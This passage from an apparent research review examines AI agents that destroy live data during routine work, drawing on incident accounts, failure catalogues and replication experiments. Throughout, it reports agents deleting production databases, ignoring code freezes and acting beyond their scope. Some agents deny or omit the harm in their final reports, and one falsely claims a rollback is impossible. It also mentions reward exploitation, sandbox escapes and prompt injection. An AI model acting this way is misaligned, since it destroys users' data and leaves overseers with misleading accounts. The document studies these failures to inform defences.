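The agent edited a text file, an easily reversible action, and an automatic process turned the edit into a deletion. Because the agent never ran a delete command on the cluster, an approval prompt on dangerous commands would probably have missed the change. The same setup also made recovery easy, because the repository still held the earlier version. The operator reverted the change and applied the restored configuration. Blended Labs reports that full recovery took roughly 11 minutes from detection.

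The post says that production was lost and that the cluster deleted everything, but also that services were "frozen" rather than crashed, so it isn't clear whether customers noticed. The author labels the transcript at the end as not quite real, so it isn't evidence of what the agent wrote. He also mentions that he once made the same mistake himself.

The second account comes from a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), which retells a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website, and nothing had failed. He had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and correct problems by itself.

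The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through a series of change files called migrations. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared completely because the outdated migration files did not include them.

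Someone skimming the command might well have approved it, since a "diff" normally compares two things. The destructive part was the address in one of its options. Backups and copies elsewhere saved some of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site. Antipov also relays that the agent stopped within minutes to check for damage and then told the developer, with an apology, that the database was gone, and that prompt report was useful.

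### What an agent's confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion at PocketOS, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing". Lemkin published similar statements from Replit's agent, which said that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. Both agents' statements were widely reported as explanations of the failures. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis, so it is not wholly reliable.

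A language model writes each reply by continuing the text in front of it. When Crane asked his question, that text presumably included the rules, the deletion and a request for an explanation, and an apology that quotes the rules is a very likely continuation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that the model's explanation comes from a separate computation after the action, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever inside the model drove the action. The model could build a convincing story from the outcome alone. Reading more transcripts would not show whether an explanation is true, because an invented one can look identical.

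The questioner also influences the answer. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* recounts how Lemkin pressed the Replit agent hard and even asked it for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team. The agent's contrition under that kind of questioning is little evidence of what caused the incident.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a model can describe a bias articulately and still be influenced by it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify a young author's answer, then told them which it was and collected their explanations. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical ones, and 68 of its 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". In the passages that the researchers read, the word mostly referred to the model's own reasoning. DeepSeek V4 also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence in the blind version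 of the test. The task is very different from running infrastructure.

"I panicked" is weaker evidence than "I didn't check the documentation", because it is a claim about an inner state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested such claims by changing the description of a situation while keeping the model's functional state the same, and found that the model's reports changed with the description.

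However, self-explanations do carry some information about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models the explanations that other models had written for their decisions, and asked them to predict what those other models would do in slightly altered situations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The same study also found highly misleading explanations, including one from Claude Opus 4.5, and a reader can't easily tell which ones are misleading.

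A confession is more useful when treated as a list of claims to check. Logs can show whether the PocketOS agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request, but not whether it "guessed". The rule it quoted most fully, and said it had broken, forbids destructive Git commands, but a request to delete a Railway volume is not a Git command. The confession may therefore overstate how clearly the instructions covered what the agent did, which matters to anyone deciding whether stricter instructions would have helped. The Replit agent was more plainly wrong when it claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

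For such cases, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* recommends reconstructing events from logs, database state, deployment history and backups rather than from the agent's own account. None of the five cases has a complete public record of these sources. The immediate errors described below are fairly well established where a command or change history is available, as it is for PocketOS and Blended Labs. They are much less certain for Replit and Kiro.

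### The cases compared

| Case | Fault under repair? | Who ran the command | Immediate error | What restored the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | No outage; the agent cited empty query results | The agent | Changed the live database during a freeze | Replit's rollback, which the agent had called impossible |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Apparently, but nobody has said what | Kiro, according to press sources | Deleted and recreated a live environment | Not stated; no data loss reported |
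| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | No outage; clearing up duplicate resources | Claude Code, after the operator saw the proposal | Ran `terraform destroy` with the old state file in place | A snapshot that AWS staff found |
| Meta, March 2026 | None reported | An employee, on an agent's advice | Opened data to staff without authorisation | No data loss reported |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | Not stated | An engineer, on an AI tool's advice | Followed advice inferred from an outdated wiki | No data loss reported |
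| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, but only in staging | Cursor's agent | Deleted the production volume | A three-month-old backup, then Railway's recovery |
| Blended Labs and Flux, June 2026 | Yes, a service that would not deploy | The agent pushed an edit; Flux made the deletion | Mistook the root configuration for a duplicate | The earlier version in Git |
| Prisma migration, July 2026 | No; reworking a website | Claude Opus 5 | Named the live database as a scratch copy | Backups and other copies, in part |

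## Incident collections: what causes recur, and what the counts leave out

Eight cases are too few to show which mistakes are typical, but three research groups have gathered much larger sets of failures from public sources and labelled what went wrong in each. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports for the ROGUE-AI catalogue, and Kumar and colleagues assembled the 487 records of the Agent Incident Registry. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 failures that users had reported on GitHub (*What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, 2026). The groups' results disagree partly because they used different rules about what to include.

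### From 253 reports to 72 real harms

Wang and colleagues built their catalogue to find incidents they could recreate as experiments. AI agents ran six rounds of web searches for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. It verified 244 incidents, 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven records remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show was blamed on an AI agent in a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed it to human error.

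About three records in ten had some detail wrong. The mistakes could have come from the press or from the searching agents, but either way, a catalogue that skipped this step would be unreliable on specifics.

The researchers then kept only incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. They dropped failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, incidents involving agents with malicious owners, and anything they would have had to train a model to reproduce. This left 199 eligible cases, of which only 29 rest on news reports alone.

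Of the 199 cases, 72 caused harm in the wild. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 28 came from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. Prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or email that the agent then obeys, accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only two of the 72 cases of real harm. No attacker was involved in 62 of those 72. The most common harm in the wild was data loss, with 32 cases, followed by data disclosure and agents breaking out of their containment, with 10 each.

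### Which mistakes recur

Each incident in the catalogue has exactly one root cause, which explains why the agent's action did harm.

| Root cause | What the agent did | Eligible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or email, as an instruction | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have confirmed, limited or narrowed | 27 |
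| Goal overreach | Pursued its goal by leaving its scope, for example by escaping a sandbox | 27 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong environment, database, path, recipient or amount | 25 |
| Untrusted component | Used a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user, such as a code freeze | 8 |
| Fabrication | Stated something false that someone relied on | 6 |
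| Failure escalation | Tried to recover from an error and made it grow into the harm | 2 |
| Manipulation | Gave in to persuasion or pressure in a conversation | 1 |

Wrong target ranks fourth in this table but first among the 72 real harms, with 23 cases. Unchecked authority follows with 21, then goal overreach with 10 and instruction disregard with 7. Almost every wrong-target case in the catalogue caused real harm, including the DataTalks.Club deletion.

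Two of the labelling rules affect these numbers. Labellers could choose "unchecked authority" only if no other cause fitted, so it is partly a leftover category. If a report named several causes, they chose the one closest to the agent's decision, which probably hides many failed repairs. "Failure escalation", meaning a repair that does more harm than the fault, is the label that best matches the subject here, but it has only two cases. The PocketOS deletion was also a failed repair, but under the second rule it would presumably be labelled "wrong target".

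Two language models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, assigned the labels independently. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.65 on whether an agent's decision had caused the harm to 0.88 on who the attacker was, if anyone. The models disagreed about at least one label on 134 incidents, and a third model, GPT-5.6-luna, resolved most of these disagreements.

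One of the researchers then read 30 random incidents and agreed with the root cause every time, though it is easier to accept a label than to choose the same one independently. In a harder test, GPT-5.6-luna labelled the 72 real harms again without seeing the existing labels. It matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the root cause in 55. This test was not fully independent either, because the same model had acted as the arbiter. It is much safer to say that wrong target and unchecked authority are both common than to rank them, because 17 root causes are in dispute and moving two cases would reverse the order.

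### Real harm and demonstrated harm

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates to get 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record had to have a source they could open and a sentence quoted from it. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all of them. The second person could see those labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people labeling independently would agree.

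Most usefully, the registry separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated harm, where a researcher showed that harm was possible. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. This percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends on how many researchers published demonstrations. Only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involve realised harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of field attacks and of failures without an adversary. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative system took the action itself, and in 40% of those that remained when they left out the ten websites that supplied the most records.

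Attackers also account for a much larger share of harmful incidents in the registry than in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Of the registry's 336 records, 81 involve realised harm, and the published figures add up to 34 of those (42%) without an adversary. The corresponding share in the ROGUE-AI catalogue is 62 of 72 (86%). Different inclusion rules probably explain much of this gap. The registry includes people who misuse agents to attack others, while Wang and colleagues left malicious owners out of the ROGUE-AI catalogue and counted threat-report campaigns separately. Most real harm in the catalogue therefore had no attacker, but this does not hold for every definition of an agent incident. Both collections still contain dozens of harmful failures without an attacker, and these are the cases relevant to destructive commands in operations work.

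The registry also isn't evidence that approvals work. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving agents that need approval and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But the approval group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, none of which caused real harm. The other two came from the field, and both caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues caution that the pattern does not identify an effect of autonomy. The registry doesn't show whether other safeguards work either, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records have no information on how any safeguard performed.

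Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives them a reason to make agents look dangerous. But they repeatedly warn against using their counts to do so.

### Complaints on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas studied users' complaints rather than news reports. GitHub projects have public issue trackers where users report problems, and they collected 16,586 issues from 13 repositories for coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used votes from three language models to select 789 issues that might describe a safety failure. People then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had no effect on operations, which left 547.

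The study sorts failures into 33 risk types under seven headings, such as system safety, security and privacy, and trust and transparency. An issue can have several labels, unlike a case in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. After training on 100 issues together, two annotators labelled validation sets of 30 and 39 issues and agreed almost perfectly with the lead researcher.

"Destructive operations", meaning irreversible commands that delete data, code or system files without authorisation, account for 134 issues (24.5%). Another 24 involve damage to the operating system or the deployment process. Data was lost in 170 issues (31.1%), and 411 (75.1%) resulted in "system degradation". The study's category of system degradation includes crashed live systems but also many other problems, so 75.1% is not the share of outages. Much of the deleted material was a developer's own code. In one of the worst examples,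 an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session.

The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction, which happened in 221 issues (40.4%). Wang and colleagues attribute a much smaller share of real harms, 7 of 72 (about 10%), to instruction disregard. Part of the difference arises because each issue could have several labels. Users may also be more likely to complain when an agent ignores a clear instruction, and to quote the instruction when they do.

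In 77 of the 134 destructive issues, the developer had asked the agent to fix a bug, and in 65 the task was setup or configuration (some issues must count under both). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that letting an agent change things, as these tasks require, makes a serious failure more likely. This is plausible, but their data can't show it, because developers may ask for bug fixes more often than for documentation. They acknowledge this in their limitations section, describing the task figures as concentrations among reported incidents rather than comparative risks.

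The study's account of underlying causes calls for even more caution. The study attributes 244 failures to the agent giving too little priority to the user's instructions, and 122 to "reward exploitation", such as commenting out code to make an error go away. But issue reports rarely contain a full record of the session, and some of the study's illustrations are agents' own explanations of what they did wrong, which are no more reliable here than in the PocketOS case.

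### The missing denominator

None of these collections gives the probability that an assistant will do harm. To estimate it, someone would have to divide the number of harmful sessions by the number of all sessions, and nobody has published the second number. The collections don't have the full first number either. What they count is roughly

*cases = sessions × harm rate × chance that a harmful session gets reported and found*

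A hundred cases could come from a hundred thousand sessions or a hundred million. An operator should be very reluctant to give an agent access to production if one session in a thousand goes wrong, but at one in a million the agent might be safer than a tired colleague.

Growth in the counts is just as ambiguous. The ROGUE-AI catalogue has 63 eligible cases from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, so the monthly rate rose about 2.6 times. If people used agents 2.6 times as much and nothing else changed, the catalogue would show the same increase. Cases without an attacker rose much faster, from 13 to 77, or about seven times as many per month. Agents may have become more error-prone, but people also gave them more access over this period, and journalists had more reason to report deletions after a few famous ones. Kumar and colleagues note that media attention and product adoption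 change over time, and they decline to interpret their yearly totals as a trend in risk.

Reporting also distorts the mix of harms. Someone whose database vanishes will notice within minutes and has something to report. If an agent loosens a firewall rule and nobody exploits it, there may never be a report. Data loss could be the most common harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue partly because it is visible. Enkrypt AI notes on the website of its *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". Comparisons between vendors have the same problem. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the ROGUE-AI incidents and Microsoft's in 11, and Wang and colleagues think such counts likely follow the size and openness of each user base.

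For the same reason, the collections can't show whether assistants are worse than people. None of them includes cases where an engineer wiped the wrong server by hand.

### Two cases from cloud operations

Only 2 of the 199 eligible cases in the ROGUE-AI catalogue fall under cloud operations. Wang and colleagues label one an untrusted instruction and the other unchecked authority. By contrast, 67 cases involve coding agents, including 21 of the 25 wrong-target errors.

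The catalogue's counts by setting understate how often agents damage live infrastructure. DataTalks.Club lost its servers and database to a cloud command, but the catalogue has no wrong-target case under cloud operations, so this one must be listed elsewhere, presumably under coding. The setting label describes where the agent was deployed, so a coding agent that damages cloud infrastructure still counts under coding.

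Relabelling would only partly help, because none of the collections records whether the system was already failing when the agent acted, so nobody can count the outage incidents separately. Incident counts therefore give almost no support to the claim that assistants are especially dangerous during outages, or to the claim that they are safe. The collections do show that agents doing ordinary work, with no attacker involved, have repeatedly destroyed data by acting on the wrong target. An outage gives an agent more opportunities to make that mistake, but only an experiment or a vendor's full logs could show whether it makes the mistake more often.

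## Controlled experiments: why a model takes the destructive step

Counting incidents can't show what caused them, because nobody can repeat the original session with one thing changed. An experimenter can come close to this in a rebuilt environment. Wang and colleagues turned 96 incidents from the ROGUE-AI catalogue into 108 experiments, which they call replications. Each one tests whether the reported cause makes an agent more likely to do the reported harm.

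### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

Wang and colleagues start each replication from a claim in a published report, which they divide into a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm. The hazard is the feature of the environment that makes an ordinary step harmful. In their version of the Replit deletion at SaaStr, the task is to fix a bug in a demo application, and the environment is a code repository under a freeze. The hazard is a test suite that uses the production database. The action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of production rows.

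Coding agents then build this environment offline in a container, a sealed-off space on one machine. The agent under test receives standing instructions that declare the code freeze, and a user tells it that the search for executives is broken. According to the project's README, preview, test and production share one database. The test setup recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs `make test` to check its fix, as most programmers would without hesitation, wipes 1,206 production records.

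The builders also make a matched control, an otherwise identical copy without the hazard. In this case, the control's tests use a temporary database, while the bug, the freeze and the user's message stay the same. After each session, code checks the database for harm. The agent's own report doesn't count because agents often omit or deny the harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

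The harm rate is the share of sessions that end in the defined harm. For a model M, the effect of the hazard H on the harm h is the difference between two harm rates:

*τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]*

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenter includes the hazard, and the second is the probability when the experimenter leaves it out. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the hazard rather than finding it. In the incident collections, no experimenter set the hazard, so systems with a shared database may differ from other systems in many other ways. Across all replications, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%), so the estimated effect is about 18 percentage points.

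A difference like this is informative only if the two copies otherwise match. Before any model is tested, code compares the copies file by file and runs a deliberately reckless script, which must cause the harm when the hazard is present and never in the control. A model from a different vendor checks that someone doing the task normally would reach the hazard. A build fails if it adds a rule, hint or pressure that the report does not mention.

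These checks can't make up for a report that leaves out how the harm happened. The accounts of the SaaStr deletion mention a shared database but no test run, so the test run in the replication appears to be a reconstruction. The experiment shows that a shared database can lead an agent to wipe production data during routine work, but SaaStr's agent may have deleted the data in a different way.

### Results from five models

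Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running each model three times in each condition. With the hazard present, harm rates ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6-luna to 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the controls, the rates were at most 1%, so the tasks alone almost never led to harm.

The averages include some incidents that have little to do with operations, such as malicious add-ons. The five models caused harm in 17% to 21% of sessions in the ten wrong-target replications, and in 29% to 44% of sessions in the 19 unchecked-authority replications.

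The paper also reports that it reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, but that figure includes many mistakes that the five main models did not make in the main runs. In those runs, 51 of the 108 replications produced no harm with any of the five models. The researchers then tried older or weaker models, which reproduced the harm in 23 of the 51 without any change to the set-up. Another 16 produced the harm after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail.

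In the Replit replication, about half of the sessions across the five models ended with the production rows deleted, compared with none of the 15 control sessions. But the results varied widely by model. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the rows in 60 repeated sessions, GPT-5.6-sol didn't in three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in one of three. Most of the deletions probably came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

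Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models for only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, while in 39 some models caused harm and others didn't. An operator who swaps one of these models for another but leaves the production password where the agent can read it shouldn't expect much improvement.

Models may still get safer over time. The 2% figure describes five models in use at about the same time, and some older models made mistakes that none of the five did. Wang and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models on the same set. The comparison leaves out 30 replications in which Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, so it is hard to say how the model would have done on the full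 set.

### Warnings, rules and safer routes

To find out why the agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues changed one element at a time and reran whole sessions. They tested each model on 7 to 11 replications in which it had already caused harm in at least two of its three sessions. The starting rates of harm are therefore very high, and the results are about preventing mistakes that a model makes reliably.

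| Change to the session | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| A note that gives the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| A note that gives the hazard and its consequence | 2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 62% |
| The user's message restates the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe route exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
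| The task names the safe route | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit replication, the most effective note was a warning to the agent that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions with notes of this kind, compared with 58% of sessions when the note included the fact but not the consequence. The neutral note was as long as the full warning, so the benefit came from the content rather than the interruption.

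Restating the rule had much less effect. An agent given a rule such as "make no changes without permission" may still not recognize that running the tests is a change. This may be part of why Lemkin's repeated instructions failed at SaaStr, although his agent isn't available for the same test. The transcripts also support this explanation. GPT-5.6-sol reviewed 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge. It found that a tool output had shown the hazard before the harm in 64 of them, but the agent never identified it as a hazard in its own text before acting.

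The safe-route results are also useful for anyone who writes internal tools. In some replications, the project already had a command that ran the tests against a temporary database, but the agents mostly ignored it unless the task named it. Adding a safer command is therefore of little use if nothing points the agent to it, and making it the default would presumably work better than naming it in the task.

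Some of the tasks put the agent under pressure, and removing that pressure lowered harm most for the two GPT models, to 16% for GPT-5.6-sol. People who ask for help during an outage often write urgently, so they may unknowingly add to the risk. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the replications do not compare a failing system with a healthy one.

Hazard warnings are of limited practical use because somebody has to know about the hazard to write one, and an operator who knows that the tests drop the production database should fix the tests. Warnings make more sense where the hazard has to stay, as with a tool whose purpose is to delete things, or where a program can detect the danger automatically, as it could with a Terraform state file that has just changed.

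### Replaying the harmful step

Rerunning whole sessions identifies a cause for a replication as a whole. To look for the cause of each harmful session, Wang and colleagues cut off 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step. They had the same model choose that step again five times without changes, and then again with a single edit to what it had read. The edits included removing the user's request for the step, adding a warning to the first or last tool output, and repeating the rule in the user's message.

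An edit counted as a cause only if it at least halved the harm rate, a neutral note in the same place did not do so, and the statistical ranges for the two harm rates did not overlap. With five repeats on each side, the last condition is met only if all five unchanged repeats end in harm and none of the edited ones do. The method will therefore miss causes that only contribute to the harm.

At least one edit passed this test in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 63 of them, the cause was a request or pressure in the task to take the harmful step. In 53, the researchers concluded that the agent never saw the hazard, because a warning in either place prevented the harm. One or both of these causes applied in 94 of the 118 sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message was enough in 32 sessions, so restating rules sometimes works, though less often than a warning.

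The label "never saw the hazard" is slightly too strong. The test shows that a plain warning would have changed the agent's choice, but the hazard could still have been in the text the model had read, as it was in 64 of the 164 transcripts that GPT-5.6-sol judged. This matters little for designing safeguards, since the warning helps either way.

In 42 sessions, the model did harm in at least four of five repeats and no edit changed this, even when the last thing it read before acting was a warning that described the hazard. These included 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49, but only two from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none from GPT-5.6-luna. The choice of model therefore barely affected how often harm occurred but strongly affected whether a warning could prevent it.

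Only 14 sessions were rare slips, in which the model usually avoided the harm when it chose again. The remaining 34 sessions fit none of these groups, probably in part because the test is so strict. If most harmful steps were slips, the common safeguard of asking the model a second time would catch many of them, but in these sessions the same model with the same information would usually make the same choice.

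The first cause is that the user requested the harmful step or pressed for it, which led the agent to take it in 63 of 208 sessions. The user did not want the harm and could not see the hazard. A perfectly obedient assistant would fail in these sessions, so an assistant has to check what a requested step will affect before carrying it out.

### Incidents that did not repeat

The results above come from a test program that Wang and colleagues wrote, but commercial products have their own instructions, tools and stopping rules. The researchers therefore ran OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, through ten replications of destructive actions, with approval prompts off in both products.

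Of the ten incidents, both products repeated the same one and no others. It comes from a bug report about Anthropic's Cowork agent. A user wants files in Apple's iCloud storage reorganised, but some of the files on the computer are only empty placeholders for contents stored online. The agent copies the placeholders and then deletes the originals. Both products did this in all three sessions, and the copies passed the check the user had asked for.

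In the other nine replications, neither product caused any harm in 27 sessions. The nine included the Replit deletion, `terraform destroy` with an old state file, and the deletion and recreation of a live environment. In the Replit replication, both products stopped and asked for permission because of the freeze.

This result is encouraging but weak for any single incident, because three sessions without harm are compatible with a true harm rate as high as 56%. The pooled result is stronger, since 27 harmless sessions put the upper limit at about 12%. The commercial products don't appear to be safer than the researchers' own program, because the same two models avoid most of the ten mistakes there too, causing harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions.

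Current models still make some destructive mistakes. GPT-5.6-luna ran a cleanup script that reached the user's home directory in 30 of 30 repeated sessions, and in another replication its recursive deletion followed links to files elsewhere, again in 30 of 30. Models seem to handle the famous accidents fairly well but fail reliably on some obscure ones. They might have learned about the famous cases in training, but that can't explain much of the difference, because three models given only the opening of each replication named the right incident in 12 of 108 attempts.

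Twelve replications never reproduced the original incident with any model or any permitted change. Seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud operations, including the versions of the Terraform and Kiro deletions that Wang and colleagues built as cloud-operations tasks. The failure to reproduce them matters because they are among the incidents closest to the subject of this report.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the public reports describe the harmful command but leave out most of the session that led to it. This seems right for Terraform, because Grigorev's agent reached `terraform destroy` only after a long, complicated evening. A test session lasts at most 26 turns, and whoever builds it would have to guess much of what came before the command. The problem is worse for Kiro, because Amazon has never published what the agent was trying to fix. A failed replication therefore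 doesn't show that a report is wrong, but it leaves the report's explanation without experimental support.

Rebuilding from a short report also gives unstable results. As a check, a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33. But the two versions agreed in only 6 of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. The general finding, that ordinary hazards cause harm and removing them prevents it, is much more reliable than the result for any particular incident.

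A simulation can show that a hazard is enough to make a model do harm, because the experimenter controls everything else. It cannot show how often real systems contain that hazard, which we would need to know to turn an 18% harm rate into a risk per working day. It also cannot show that the hazard caused the original accident, though a company that kept full session logs could replay its own incident with far less guesswork.

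### Correct work and false blame

During an incident, people often blame the wrong thing at first. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a person or a document wrongly blames a piece of finished work for a later fault. This situation is closer to a mistaken repair than most of the ROGUE-AI replications are.

The study used 365 tasks, and in every scored run the work was correct before the accusation arrived. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, such as the ticket that approved it. The deciding fact was somewhere the agent could not look, such as an outside provider's dashboard. The accusation did not include a remedy. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

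In one task, an infrastructure lead blames a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch and asks the agent to resolve it. There is no replacement certificate, so removing the current one would break every secure connection to the site. After the session, a program replays 60 connection attempts against the system as the agent left it. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement but deleted the certificate's entry anyway, which took down the site's secure service. Three other models with the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

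Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in about 20%, GPT-5.6-Sol in 48% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60%. These rates come from replaying events, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a transcript. The models differ far more here than in the ROGUE-AI replications, which suggests that models vary more in their resistance to blame than in their ability to notice a hazard.

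Weaker models mostly did damage by accepting the blame and then acting on it. Stronger models did less damage overall, but when they did any, they had often already cited the evidence that the work was correct. Both Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had done so in nearly 60% of their damaging runs. The exact share is uncertain because a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) judged whether an agent had used the evidence, and it matched experts in 88% of the runs they audited. An operator who reads a sensible summary of the evidence shouldn't assume that the agent's next command will be consistent with it.

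Of all the types of pressure in the study, an accusation from someone in authority led to the most damage. When the accusation was in the project's standing context, which an agent treats as background to its job, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. In a real incident, a senior engineer's hunch in the shared notes could easily have the same effect.

The study also tested a written rule against rolling back, deleting or reversing verified work without new evidence that the agent could check in the workspace. The rule reduced the share of damaging runs from 42% to 13% for GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, run in four agent programs. Two gates blocked irreversible actions until the agent gave such evidence or, in one design, until a user confirmed again. The gates reduced the share to 11% or 12%.

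The type of rule may explain why this result seems to contradict the ROGUE-AI finding that restating a rule does little. The ROGUE-AI rules mostly forbid something in general terms, while this one gives the agent a test to apply before a specific kind of action. This rule also suits the benchmark unusually well. Mao and colleagues made every accusation false and the decisive evidence unavailable to the agent, so an agent that refuses to reverse anything can never be wrong.

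In a real outage, the accusation is often true. It is reasonable to suspect a recent change, and rolling it back is a standard mitigation. An agent following the evidence rule might refuse a rollback that would have ended the outage. The study did not include justified accusations, so it does not show how much harm the rule would do. A sensible version would probably allow easily reversed changes and require evidence only for the others.

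### Risky shortcuts

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a wider range of everyday tasks, 716 in all, and recorded what each agent did in an isolated project workspace. In 186 of the tasks, the request was reasonable and no attacker was involved, but the agent could choose a dangerous way to do the job, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do, or making every file writable by everyone to get past a permission error. The models broke the safety rules in 68.3% of these runs, compared with 70.1% in tasks where an attacker had planted instructions in the project.

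Another 241 tasks had a warning somewhere in the workspace, such as a README or a code comment, that the request would be unsafe there. The violation rate in these tasks was even higher, at 82.5%. Hazard warnings succeeded in the ROGUE-AI replications, but those came with every tool output and stated the consequence, whereas a SABER agent had to find the warning and work out the consequence itself. SABER also has no version of these tasks without the warning, so it's unclear from this rate whether the warnings helped a little or not at all.

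SABER's totals are less informative than ROGUE-AI's, mainly because SABER lacks matched controls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate, at 54.7% excluding runs in which it failed the task or refused without good reason, and about 47% counting all runs. Rules written for each task flag dangerous commands, and a language model can then add violations but cannot cancel those the rules flagged, so it can correct missed violations but not false positives. Recommending an unsafe action also counts as a violation, even if the agent never runs it.

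Comparisons within the benchmark are more reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher violation rate than the older DeepSeek-V3 (79.6% against 72.4%) but failed far fewer tasks. A model that can complete more of a task also reaches more of its dangerous steps. Hu and colleagues reran 100 tasks with three agent programs, and the average violation rate stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%. They acknowledge that their containers do not reproduce cloud permissions or long-running services, which are central to most operational incidents.

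### Doing more than the user asked

An agent can also complete its task properly but cause damage in the process. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this overeager behaviour in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In their main example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, `.env.old`, looks like rubbish but is the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

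The Overeager-Gen benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs in four agent products. Its most useful experiment uses 76 pairs of prompts that are identical except that one includes a statement of what the user permits. In Claude Code, removing the statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers treated this as a measurement problem, because a benchmark that spells out the permitted scope makes agents look safer than they are. Operators can easily apply the finding by stating what the agent may touch. The benefit is probably smaller than these pairs suggest, though. When the researchers also varied four other features of the scenarios, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

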